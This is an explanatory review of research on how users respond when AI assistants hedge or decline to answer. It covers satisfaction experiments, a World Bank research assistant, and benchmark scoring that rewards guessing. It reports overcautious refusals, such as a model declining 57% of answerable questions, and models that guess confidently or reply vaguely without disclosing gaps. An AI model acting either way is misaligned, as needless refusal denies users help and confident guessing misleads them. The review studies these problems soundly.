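In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no hedges gave the same final answer as the AI 81% of the time, although the AI was right only half the time. The first-person hedges made people less keen to use this system, which was sensible because people did better without it. A company that judged the hedges by satisfaction or repeat use might have removed them.

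Lower trust is good when users trusted the assistant too much. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its hedges lower this estimate to 65%. If the assistant is right 50% of the time, the user's error has halved, from 30 points to 15. If it is right 95% of the time, the error has doubled, from 15 points to 30, and the user will waste time checking correct answers or ignore them.

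The experiments may make overtrust look more common than it is in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that the AI often got wrong. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of Steyvers and colleagues' original 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 they selected for the experiment. They wanted a mix of questions on which the model was more and less confident, which is a good way to study hedges but makes the assistant seem less accurate than it is. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a hedge that lowers trust in every answer is harder to justify now than it was in 2023.

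A user who doubts an answer can ask more questions instead of rejecting it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in most studies of reliance, people accept or override a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users rephrase their questions, refine the replies and combine parts of several. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but these sound like tension headaches" can ask what else would cause a headache every evening, and might then learn that carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is a possible cause.

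## What do users do when an AI declines to answer?

Unlike a hedged answer, an abstention gives users nothing to act on or check. Users are much less satisfied with an abstention than with an answer, even a false one. But a few abstentions don't seem to change most people's overall opinion of the assistant. The best evidence for both findings is the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which people saw correct answers, false answers and abstentions in a single session.

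### Eighteen questions and three kinds of reply

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 people in the United States in February 2026 and divided them into five groups with similar backgrounds. Everyone saw 18 general questions, such as whether you should wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow powdered glass. They clicked a button after each question, and a reply appeared as if the AI were typing it.

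One group's AI answered all 18 questions, giving 9 correct and 9 false answers. In two groups, it abstained on 2 questions and gave 8 correct and 8 false answers. In the other two, it abstained on 4 and gave 7 correct and 7 false answers. In each pair, one group saw only that the AI had abstained, while the other also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The researchers rotated the questions, so a question that got a correct answer for one person got a false answer or an abstention for another.

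Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5:

| | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstained | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 abstentions, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 abstentions, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

They also rated each answer's accuracy, giving correct answers about 3.9 out of 5 and false ones about 3.1. So they partly recognized the false answers but were still more satisfied with them than with abstentions.

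This doesn't mean that people like being misinformed, because nobody told participants which answers were false until the end. The 3.1 rating is near the middle of the accuracy scale, so many of them were probably comparing an answer that might be right with no answer at all, and it is reasonable to prefer the first. The question may also have lowered satisfaction with abstentions by asking how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer" when the AI hadn't given one. When the researchers later asked participants whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none, the average response was neutral (3.0 out of 5).

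Abstaining also lowered people's average satisfaction over the whole session. It was 3.38 for the AI that always answered and 3.21 for the one that abstained twice and gave reasons, a difference that was only just statistically clear. But the abstentions in this experiment replaced as many correct answers as false ones. A good assistant would abstain mainly when its answer would have been false. If both abstentions had replaced false answers, the ratings in the table imply an average of about 3.26:

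$$\frac{9 \times 3.77 + 7 \times 2.99 + 2 \times 1.91}{18} \approx 3.26$$

This is still below 3.38, so even perfectly placed abstentions would have made people slightly less satisfied. The result could be different if people found out which answers were false, since someone who regretted following one might well rate it below 1.91.

### When does a reason help?

When the AI abstained twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. It made no difference which of the two reasons the AI gave.

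Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for abstaining too often. Participants may instead have tired of the wording. They saw each reason once with two abstentions but twice with four, and a stock phrase is less convincing the second time. An assistant that explained what was missing in each case might do better.

Giving reasons may also have helped when the AI abstained often. At the end of the session, people who had seen reasons viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, by about a third of a point out of 5, and this benefit didn't clearly depend on how often the AI had abstained. The researchers treated this measure as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the satisfaction ratings.

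Users were no less satisfied with bare abstentions when they were frequent than when they were rare, but the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. Rare abstentions already averaged 1.23 on a scale whose lowest score is 1, so ratings of frequent ones had little room to fall.

### Do abstentions change what people think of the system?

Participants' final overall scores for the AI didn't clearly differ between the five groups. The AI that always answered scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the four that abstained (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). A large loss of goodwill is therefore unlikely, at least after one session with up to four abstentions.

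An earlier study of a simpler kind of AI suggests the same. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) studied programs that suggest a label for each item in a dataset. According to Nahar and colleagues, people thought programs that withheld a label when uncertain were as competent and trustworthy as those that labeled everything.

Participants disliked the abstentions but not the system that produced them, perhaps partly because at least 14 of the 18 replies were answers, which probably had more influence on the overall score. Half of those answers were false in every group, so no version of the AI was good. Each participant also saw only one version. People who could compare an AI that abstained with one that always answered might have preferred the one that always answered.

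Nahar and colleagues found no sign that abstaining sometimes makes an AI's other answers more credible, though users might reason that it answers only when it is fairly sure. Compared with people who hadn't seen the AI abstain, those who had didn't rate its other answers as more accurate or think it was more confident in them.

Participants did not trust the AI's remaining answers more when it declined to answer some questions. They were right not to, because the AI that abstained was no more accurate when it did answer. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to trust the remaining answers more if the AI declined the questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

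### People who want definite answers

People differ in what psychologists call the *need for cognitive closure*, or how much they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it before the session by asking people how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

We might expect people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions, but they weren't. The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was about 1.9 points whether people's need for closure was low, average or high. The difference appeared in their ratings of the whole system:

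| Need for closure | AI that always answered | AIs that abstained (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.30 |
| Average | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| High | 3.64 | 3.23 |

"Low" and "high" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average need for closure. Only the gap in the bottom row is statistically clear. Ratings of the abstaining systems were almost the same at every level of need for closure, while the rating of the AI that always answered rose by more than half a point from low to high. Nahar and colleagues nevertheless describe people with a high need for closure as judging the abstaining systems more negatively. The rise comes from only 121 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

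People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. So an assistant that guessed to please them would give them more false answers, which they would be less likely to notice.

### Questions that nobody needed answered

The participants had not asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a false answer, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone asking what dose to give a sick child would probably find an abstention far more frustrating than a participant did. But a false answer would also harm them, and they might prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

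The choice of questions also made declining look unusually bad. They came from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions with known answers, and the researchers left out obscure topics, so an AI that says it can't find enough information about, for example, washing chicken looks incompetent. People may be more forgiving when the question is hard or when nobody knows the answer, as patients seem to be with some kinds of doubt, but this experiment didn't test that.

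Because the replies were ready-made, participants couldn't rephrase a question, add details or ask where else to look. In real use, someone might do any of these after an abstention and still get an answer. The instructions also described the study as being about judging the accuracy of AI answers, which could have made abstentions seem worse because they gave participants nothing to judge.

Nearly three quarters of the participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. The highest abstention rate they saw was 22%. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama model wrongly declined to answer 57% of answerable questions, and users could rate a system like that much worse.

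### What earlier studies of refusals add

Before this experiment, most research on AI refusals either combined abstentions with other refusals or looked only at policy refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran one study on requests the AI technically could not fulfil and another on requests its rules forbade. They compared a brief refusal without a reason with three other styles: factual, diverting and opinionated. People found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. A later study's version of that style declines the request but offers related information.

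That later study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covered only policy refusals. The researchers assigned 480 people harmless or harmful motives for asking various questions. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone who wants to offend people. Participants then rated replies the researchers had prepared in advance.

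Whatever motive they were assigned, participants preferred a full answer to any refusal and rated flat refusals lowest. Refusals that gave a reason or pointed to a related topic did somewhat better. The best-liked refusal was "partial compliance", a deliberately vague reply in which the AI gives general information without saying that it is holding anything back. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings on positive measures, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

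Developers could do harm by applying this result to abstention. A vague reply may be a sensible way to avoid giving dangerous instructions, but an assistant that replies vaguely when it doesn't know the answer, without saying so, hides its uncertainty. The user may assume the reply covers everything there is to know.

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question, see replies from two AI models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, using software to sort the replies by type:

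| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer that mentions the model's limits | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users penalized ethical refusals much more than refusals due to the model's limits. After Pasch adjusted for the competing models and for features such as reply length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a refusal due to limits. Studies of policy refusals therefore probably overstate how much people dislike abstentions.

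A rough comparison from the table also suggests that users prefer a hedged answer to no answer. Answers that mention the model's limits are often hedges. For example, the model might say it can't predict a football team's lineup for sure but suggest one based on past matches. Answers that mention limits lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points, half as much as refusals due to the model's limits.

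However, the data don't show which answers were correct. A model that declined may have lost to a good answer, which the user was right to prefer, or to a confident false one. The "limits" category is also broader than abstention. It includes replies such as "I don't have access to real-time data" to a question about the price of gold, where the model lacks a tool rather than being unsure. Li and colleagues use a similarly broad category, which even includes refusals on the grounds that an AI has no body or emotions.

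For refusals that cited the model's limits, greater length didn't clearly help, but staying close to the content of the user's question helped slightly. This fits the suspicion that people object to stock phrases, but it is only a correlation, since nobody randomly varied how the models worded their refusals.

These studies give good reason to think that people dislike bare refusals of any kind and prefer some explanation or alternative. They are much weaker evidence of how much people dislike an honest "I don't know", because a user who gets a policy refusal may believe that the assistant could have answered but chose not to. None of the three studies examined whether people would have been better off with the refusal than with the answer.

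### When the AI guesses, people stop saying "I don't know"

An assistant that guesses instead of declining to answer may also affect whether its users recognize what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that this AI nearly always got wrong.

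In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Here are its results, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the other two columns:

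| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When the AI guessed, correct answers fell from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly. In an experiment that also measured confidence, people's average confidence in their answers was 30% without the AI and 76% with it.

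Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less and decline more often, but most still answered when they shouldn't have. At these rates, people with the AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The pattern was similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as AI answers do above the results in many search engines.

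Nahar and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kaate and colleagues (2025), in which users questioned AI-generated characters about things the characters had no information on. The AI made up an answer 52% of the time, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

These results strengthen the case for abstaining when a guess would probably be wrong. People are more satisfied with a guess, but it can leave them confident in a wrong answer. Satisfaction ratings don't measure this harm, and that omission matters more if developers train models on those ratings.

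But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't include a group whose AI said "I don't know", and the people without an AI are only a rough substitute for one. An abstention might encourage users to admit that they don't know either, or it might irritate them into guessing. The experiments also don't show what happens when the AI hedges its guess.

The AI's poor accuracy matters too. If an assistant is usually right, it is sensible for people to adopt its answer instead of declining to answer. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right when the researchers tested them, though all of them missed the one about what kind of vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. An assistant that abstained on all six would have withheld several correct answers to avoid one wrong one.

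## Would people stop using an assistant that often says "I don't know"?

Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly. The people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment disliked abstentions, but they attended only one session and had no other assistant to switch to. The best evidence from everyday use comes from a research assistant that at first declined about half of its questions. Most users interviewed welcomed its honesty, though a few said they would go elsewhere if it declined too often. Even if users stay, their dislike of uncertainty can lead developers to train and test models in ways that make assistants guess more.

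### The prediction that users would leave

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, people used to confident answers would quickly give up on it. Xing was responding to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech which argues that developers should stop rewarding models for guessing. Xing thought the proposal might reduce hallucinations but would ruin the product.

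Xing's evidence was an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with its display when it flagged a measurement as uncertain than when it showed a confident reading, even if that reading later proved wrong. The article gave no figures. The flags also appeared in bad weather or during equipment calibration, when people might have looked at the display less anyway. A flagged reading is a hedge, so we can learn little about abstention from this example.

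The 30% isn't a measurement either. Xing called it a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis, but that analysis concerns facts in training data, not questions from users. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper in the journal Nature, some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. People rarely ask a chatbot for such obscure birthdays, so the share of questions that call for an "I don't know" could be much lower than 30%.

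However, Xing thought abstention was worthwhile for uses where mistakes are expensive, such as managing infrastructure. The main field study took place in a professional setting of this kind.

### An assistant that declined half its questions

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about economic development using only World Bank reports. From May to August 2025, more than 2,000 people in 116 countries signed up to use it, including academics, officials and charity workers. They asked, for example, which kinds of infrastructure hold back digital technology in Nigeria and Kenya.

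After AVA drafts an answer, a second model scores how many of the draft's claims the reports directly support and how well the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA says it doesn't know, explains what evidence is missing, and suggests rewording the question or asking about a related topic that the reports cover better. This is much more helpful than the stock phrases in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

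At first AVA had only about 50 reports to draw on, and it declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions. On July 9 the developers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the rate fell below 10% and stayed there. They didn't change how much evidence AVA needed before it would answer, so the rate fell because AVA had more evidence, not because it had started to guess.

Over the whole period, 26.6% of users came back for at least one more session. Karnatak and colleagues consider this comparable to or better than the usual figure for productivity apps. In a pop-up survey of 100 users, 72% said they were satisfied and would recommend AVA to a colleague. In a later survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that its insights were accurate and trustworthy.

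These surveys probably overstate how much people liked AVA, because those who gave up on it had little reason to reply. Only 243 of the 2,212 people offered immediate access completed the final survey. Users who had filled in the first survey also seem to have been keener than the rest, since 33% of those whose sessions the researchers could trace came back (254 of 760).

### What users said about being told "I don't know"

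The researchers also interviewed 20 users, and most welcomed the abstentions. Several took them as proof that AVA didn't make things up, and contrasted it with chatbots that answer even when the answer is uncertain. One user, a researcher, called "I don't know" "half of the answer", because it pointed to a gap in the evidence. Others took it as a cue to reword the question, and one kept rewording until AVA gave an answer.

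Two of the 20 users saw the abstentions as a limitation. One of them said that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another user thought "I don't know" sounded rude and would have preferred a suggestion, such as "do you mean…?" Karnatak and colleagues report that repeated abstentions led some users to switch to other tools while the library was small. After it grew, users tended to see the remaining abstentions as a sign of caution.

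This gives Xing's prediction some support, since some people did go elsewhere when the assistant often abstained. But the interviewees had volunteered, and people who volunteer to talk about a tool for an hour usually like it. The interviewer was also the paper's first author, who had worked on the study as an intern at the World Bank, so some interviewees may have held back criticism to be polite.

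AVA's users also had an easy alternative. Many described using ChatGPT for brainstorming and drafting, and AVA for facts they needed to cite, so they could switch to ChatGPT when AVA abstained. Someone who uses one assistant for everything might find an abstention more annoying, or might put up with it because switching takes more effort.

One survey result suggests that AVA led people to use other AI services less. Of those who had used AVA, 24% said they had also used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of those still waiting for access. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, and the 24% leaves out anyone who tried AVA, went back to ChatGPT and didn't answer the survey.

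### Why the return rate doesn't settle the question

The 26.6% figure combines people who joined when AVA declined most of their questions with people who joined when it declined few. Karnatak and colleagues compared returning and one-time users by region, type of employer and experience with AI, and found the two groups broadly similar. They did not report whether people were less likely to return if AVA declined more of their questions.

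Even comparing the two periods wouldn't isolate the effect of abstaining. When the library grew, AVA declined fewer questions, but it also had far more material for the questions it did answer. People who joined in late August had only a few days to come back. And someone who got everything they needed in one visit counts as not returning, just like someone who left dissatisfied.

Counting the abstentions each user saw could be misleading too, because people who use an assistant more will see more of them. If the assistant abstains on 10% of questions, someone who asks two questions has a 19% chance of seeing at least one abstention, while someone who asks ten has a 65% chance. Abstentions could then seem to encourage people to return, only because the keenest users had asked more questions.

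The study randomly assigned people to get AVA immediately or to wait, and found no clear effect on how much time they said AI tools saved them. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. To measure it, researchers would have to give everyone the same library, randomly vary how much evidence the assistant needs before it answers, and record who comes back. One version of the assistant would also have to guess, since an unhelpful abstention may drive people away less than an answer they later discover is false.

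We can't yet tell from general chatbot logs whether people would stop using an assistant that often says "I don't know". In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users who had asked for information were more inclined to dispute a refusal than to ask for evidence or confirmation. But users who disputed a refusal were still using the chatbot, and the logs don't show who stopped.

### Uncertain advice over repeated use

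*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how people react to hedges over time. The study tested a scheduling tool with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool recommended hours to work and estimated what the driver would earn. Nobody can predict such earnings exactly, and the drivers could compare each estimate with what they made.

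Some drivers saw a single average for the week, and others saw an average for each day. A third version added a low and a high estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The last version gave the same range but worded it more cautiously, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average" instead of saying "it is estimated that you will earn".

The ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. One explanation is that a range is wrong less often. If a driver makes $430, a prediction of $500 is off by $70, but a prediction of $400 to $600 is right. Trust also depended on how accurate drivers thought the estimates had been. The cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much. With so few drivers and four versions, these results are tentative,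 and every version gave the driver a number to plan around.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied repeated use of a more chatbot-like adviser. People played 50 rounds of a quiz about obscure capital cities with an AI called Marvin. In each round they saw how Marvin phrased an answer, decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later, and found out whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up.

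In one version, Marvin sounded sure whenever it was right and unsure whenever it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, people relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the unsure ones. In another version, Marvin made five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds and then went back to matching its wording to its accuracy. People's scores stayed lower in the later rounds. The early mistakes seem to have made Marvin's wording less useful to them even after it became reliable again.

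The players had good reasons to value hedges. They could look up an answer without penalty, and they got immediate feedback, whereas users of a real assistant often never learn that an answer was wrong. Each version also had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying, which would also have removed some who tried and did badly.

### Why tests reward guessing

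Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks score a model by the percentage of questions it gets right. Answering "I don't know" then earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses tends to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

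Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave little or no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, AI graders score replies to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a fair answer containing a hallucination would probably score 5 or 6.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*. At the threshold, answering and abstaining should be worth the same on average, so

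$$t \times 1 - (1-t) \times L = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

if it answers. This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score on accuracy alone | Expected score with *t* = 0.75 | Better choice with *t* = 0.75 |
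|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in Marvin's quiz, and at 0.9 it loses 9. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so the model can adjust how readily it guesses.

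The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions such as the years in which a 19th-century Mexican politician was vice president. The last row here applies the threshold of 0.75 to their results:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
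| Score per 100 questions with *t* = 0.75 | −46 | −210 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, GPT-5-mini scores much better than o4-mini, but a model that declined every question would have beaten both. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about the penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives similar figures from an earlier test, with abstention rates of 52% for GPT-5-mini and 1% for o4-mini.

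GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When the researchers told it that only right answers would count and that it should guess if unsure, it answered nearly every question. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 1 in 11 of the extra answers was right.

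Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the penalty would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They gave four leading models from 2025 a simple safeguard: each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. But all four scored higher with the safeguard when the question included a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, and Gemini's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, which means they were still answering when they should have declined.

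A developer who adopted these scores would still have to choose a threshold for real users, who seldom say how sure they want the assistant to be. The scoring also has no separate category for hedges, so each one must count as either an answer or an abstention.

### How raters' dislike of doubt reaches the model

People's reactions also affect models more directly. After a model's first stage of training, developers commonly ask people which of two replies is better. They use these choices to train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict which replies people will like. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident replies, the assistant learns to sound confident.

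In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that models seldom expressed doubt unless asked to. Even when asked, the models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and only 53% of the confidently phrased answers were right. To find the origin of this overconfidence, the researchers compared models before and after training on human ratings, examined reward models and studied the ratings themselves. They concluded that this training was an important cause, and that the human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

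Chatbot Arena users in a later study by Pasch (2025) also tended to vote against replies that mentioned the model's limits. Developers use such votes to compare models and can also train on them.

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer the confident reply. If two replies are both right, the one without the hedge is more useful. But this preference becomes a problem when raters can't tell which replies are right. Suppose they choose the confident version of a reply 60% of the time, whether or not it is true. Training on those choices would teach the model that hedging is never the better option, even though raters chose the hedged version 40% of the time. Raters who had time to check the facts might choose differently, at least when the confident reply was false.

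Users may never get the chance to stop using an assistant that often says "I don't know". Developers who expect people to dislike such an assistant, or who train it on the ratings of people who do, will release one that guesses instead.

### What developers ask for and what models do

Developers' written rules call for more candor about uncertainty than the ratings reward. OpenAI says its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, treats expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification as better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

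Such rules don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that the December 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. A model that answers whenever it has at least a 10% chance of being right would comply, and so would one that requires a 90% chance, but users would have very different experiences with them.

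Recent tests show that leading models do differ in this way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on hard factual questions from many fields. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46.

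We can estimate abstention rates from these scores. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. Since its score was 46, it must have gotten about 22% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 10% for abstentions and any partly correct answers. So when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. With a threshold of 0.75, its score would be about 2, hardly better than if it had declined every question.

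Gemini 4 Carbon must have declined more often. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which answered 66% correctly, so its own accuracy was at most 66%. With a score of 54, it got at most about 12% wrong and left at least 22% without a full answer. It left questions without a full answer at least twice as often as Claude Fable 5.1 and still ranked first.

That rate isn't far below the 30% at which Xing expected users to leave, but the benchmark uses questions that are difficult for models. Most everyday questions are easier, and an assistant that can search the web should need to decline less often, just as AVA declined less often once it had more to read. Ordinary users of Gemini 4 Carbon should therefore see abstentions much less often than the benchmark suggests.

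## Do findings about doctors predict how users react to AI?

Research on patients correctly predicts the direction of most reactions to an unsure AI, but not their size. Patients and AI users both dislike a bare "I don't know", and neither group seems to reject an adviser over a single admission of doubt. But a doctor can do more than a chatbot to resolve the doubt, and users can leave a chatbot more easily than patients can leave a doctor. Researchers have often compared human and AI advisers, but don't seem to have tested whether the same admission does more damage to one than to the other.

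### Seven predictions

The table lists predictions about AI based on findings about patients. The results on satisfaction and overall ratings come from Nahar and colleagues, the figures on agreement from Kim and colleagues, and the votes from Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

| Prediction from patients | Result with AI | Verdict | Strength of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare "I don't know" lowers satisfaction | Bare abstentions scored 1.2 out of 5, and false answers 3.0 | Correct | Strong |
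| A reason or next step reduces the loss | Reasons raised ratings of rare abstentions to 1.9, but didn't clearly help when abstentions were more frequent | Partly correct | Moderate |
| Some people take doubt as a sign of honesty | Some users in small studies said so | Correct | Weak |
| People follow unsure advice less | "I'm not sure" lowered agreement from 81% to 75% | Correct | Fairly strong |
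| One admission doesn't ruin the overall judgment | Two or four abstentions caused no clear fall in ratings of the system | Correct | Moderate, from single sessions |
| People who compare two advisers prefer the franker one | Answers that mentioned the AI's limits won 30% of votes and lost 39% | Incorrect so far | Weak |
| Frank doubt causes worry | The main experiments didn't measure worry | Untested | None |

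The prediction about honesty could hardly fail, because it needs only a few people to see admitted uncertainty as honest. Some of the 24 chatbot users in a study described by Aalborg University found uncertain replies more honest and humble. Participants still rated confident answers as more credible, although one lost trust in the chatbot when it was "too assertive". In interviews, AVA's users also praised its honesty. Neither study shows how common this reaction is.

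Giving a reason for not answering seems to help without hiding the AI's uncertainty. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study didn't think the AI was any more confident when it gave a reason. This counts slightly against the suspicion that patients like gentler admissions of uncertainty only because they don't notice the uncertainty. The evidence that suggesting a next step helps is weaker, because no experiment has tested the effect of adding only a next step when the AI declines to answer.

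The evidence on whether people follow advice is better for AI than for doctors, because Kim and colleagues recorded people's answers, whereas the 71 parents only said what they would do. The AI results therefore make the parents' predictions more believable, but we set out to check whether findings about doctors predict how users react to AI.

In Cox and colleagues' videos, 64% of viewers preferred the franker doctor. This finding failed to predict votes in Chatbot Arena, where only about 43%, leaving out ties, went to the answer that mentioned limits. The reason may be how much help was offered, and may have little to do with the difference between doctors and machines. The franker doctor explained more and still gave the patient a plan, while an AI that mentions its limits may be about to give less help.

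The most troublesome gap concerns worry, because it was the only rating that clearly changed in Cox and colleagues' experiment. They also cite a study in which patients with endometriosis, a painful disease involving tissue similar to the lining of the womb, tended to consider being told about uncertainty the lesser of two evils. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night might feel the same, or might be more frightened because nobody is there to reassure them.

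### Rating a reply and rating an adviser

The loss of satisfaction looks far larger for AI than for doctors. In Johnson and colleagues' study, satisfaction with a filmed doctor was 0.4 points lower on a 1-to-7 scale when he admitted doubt and prescribed anyway, a drop of about 7% of the scale's range. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, an AI response that simply declined to answer scored about 1.75 points lower than a false answer on a 1-to-5 scale, or 44% of the range.

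But Johnson and colleagues' viewers rated a whole consultation, in which the doctor also gave the patient a prescription, while Nahar and colleagues' participants rated a single sentence that gave them nothing. If we average the participants' ratings over all 18 replies, the AI that abstained twice without a reason scores about 3.13, compared with 3.38 for the one that always answered, a gap of about 6% of the scale. With four such abstentions, the gap grows to about 12%.

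The AI's loss can look larger or smaller than the doctor's, depending on how many other replies we include. A fair comparison would have people rate similar replies from both.

### The same advice from a nurse and an AI

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) came close to this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. They gave 1,502 American adults the same health advice and told them, at random, that it came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants read three written conversations, about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility.

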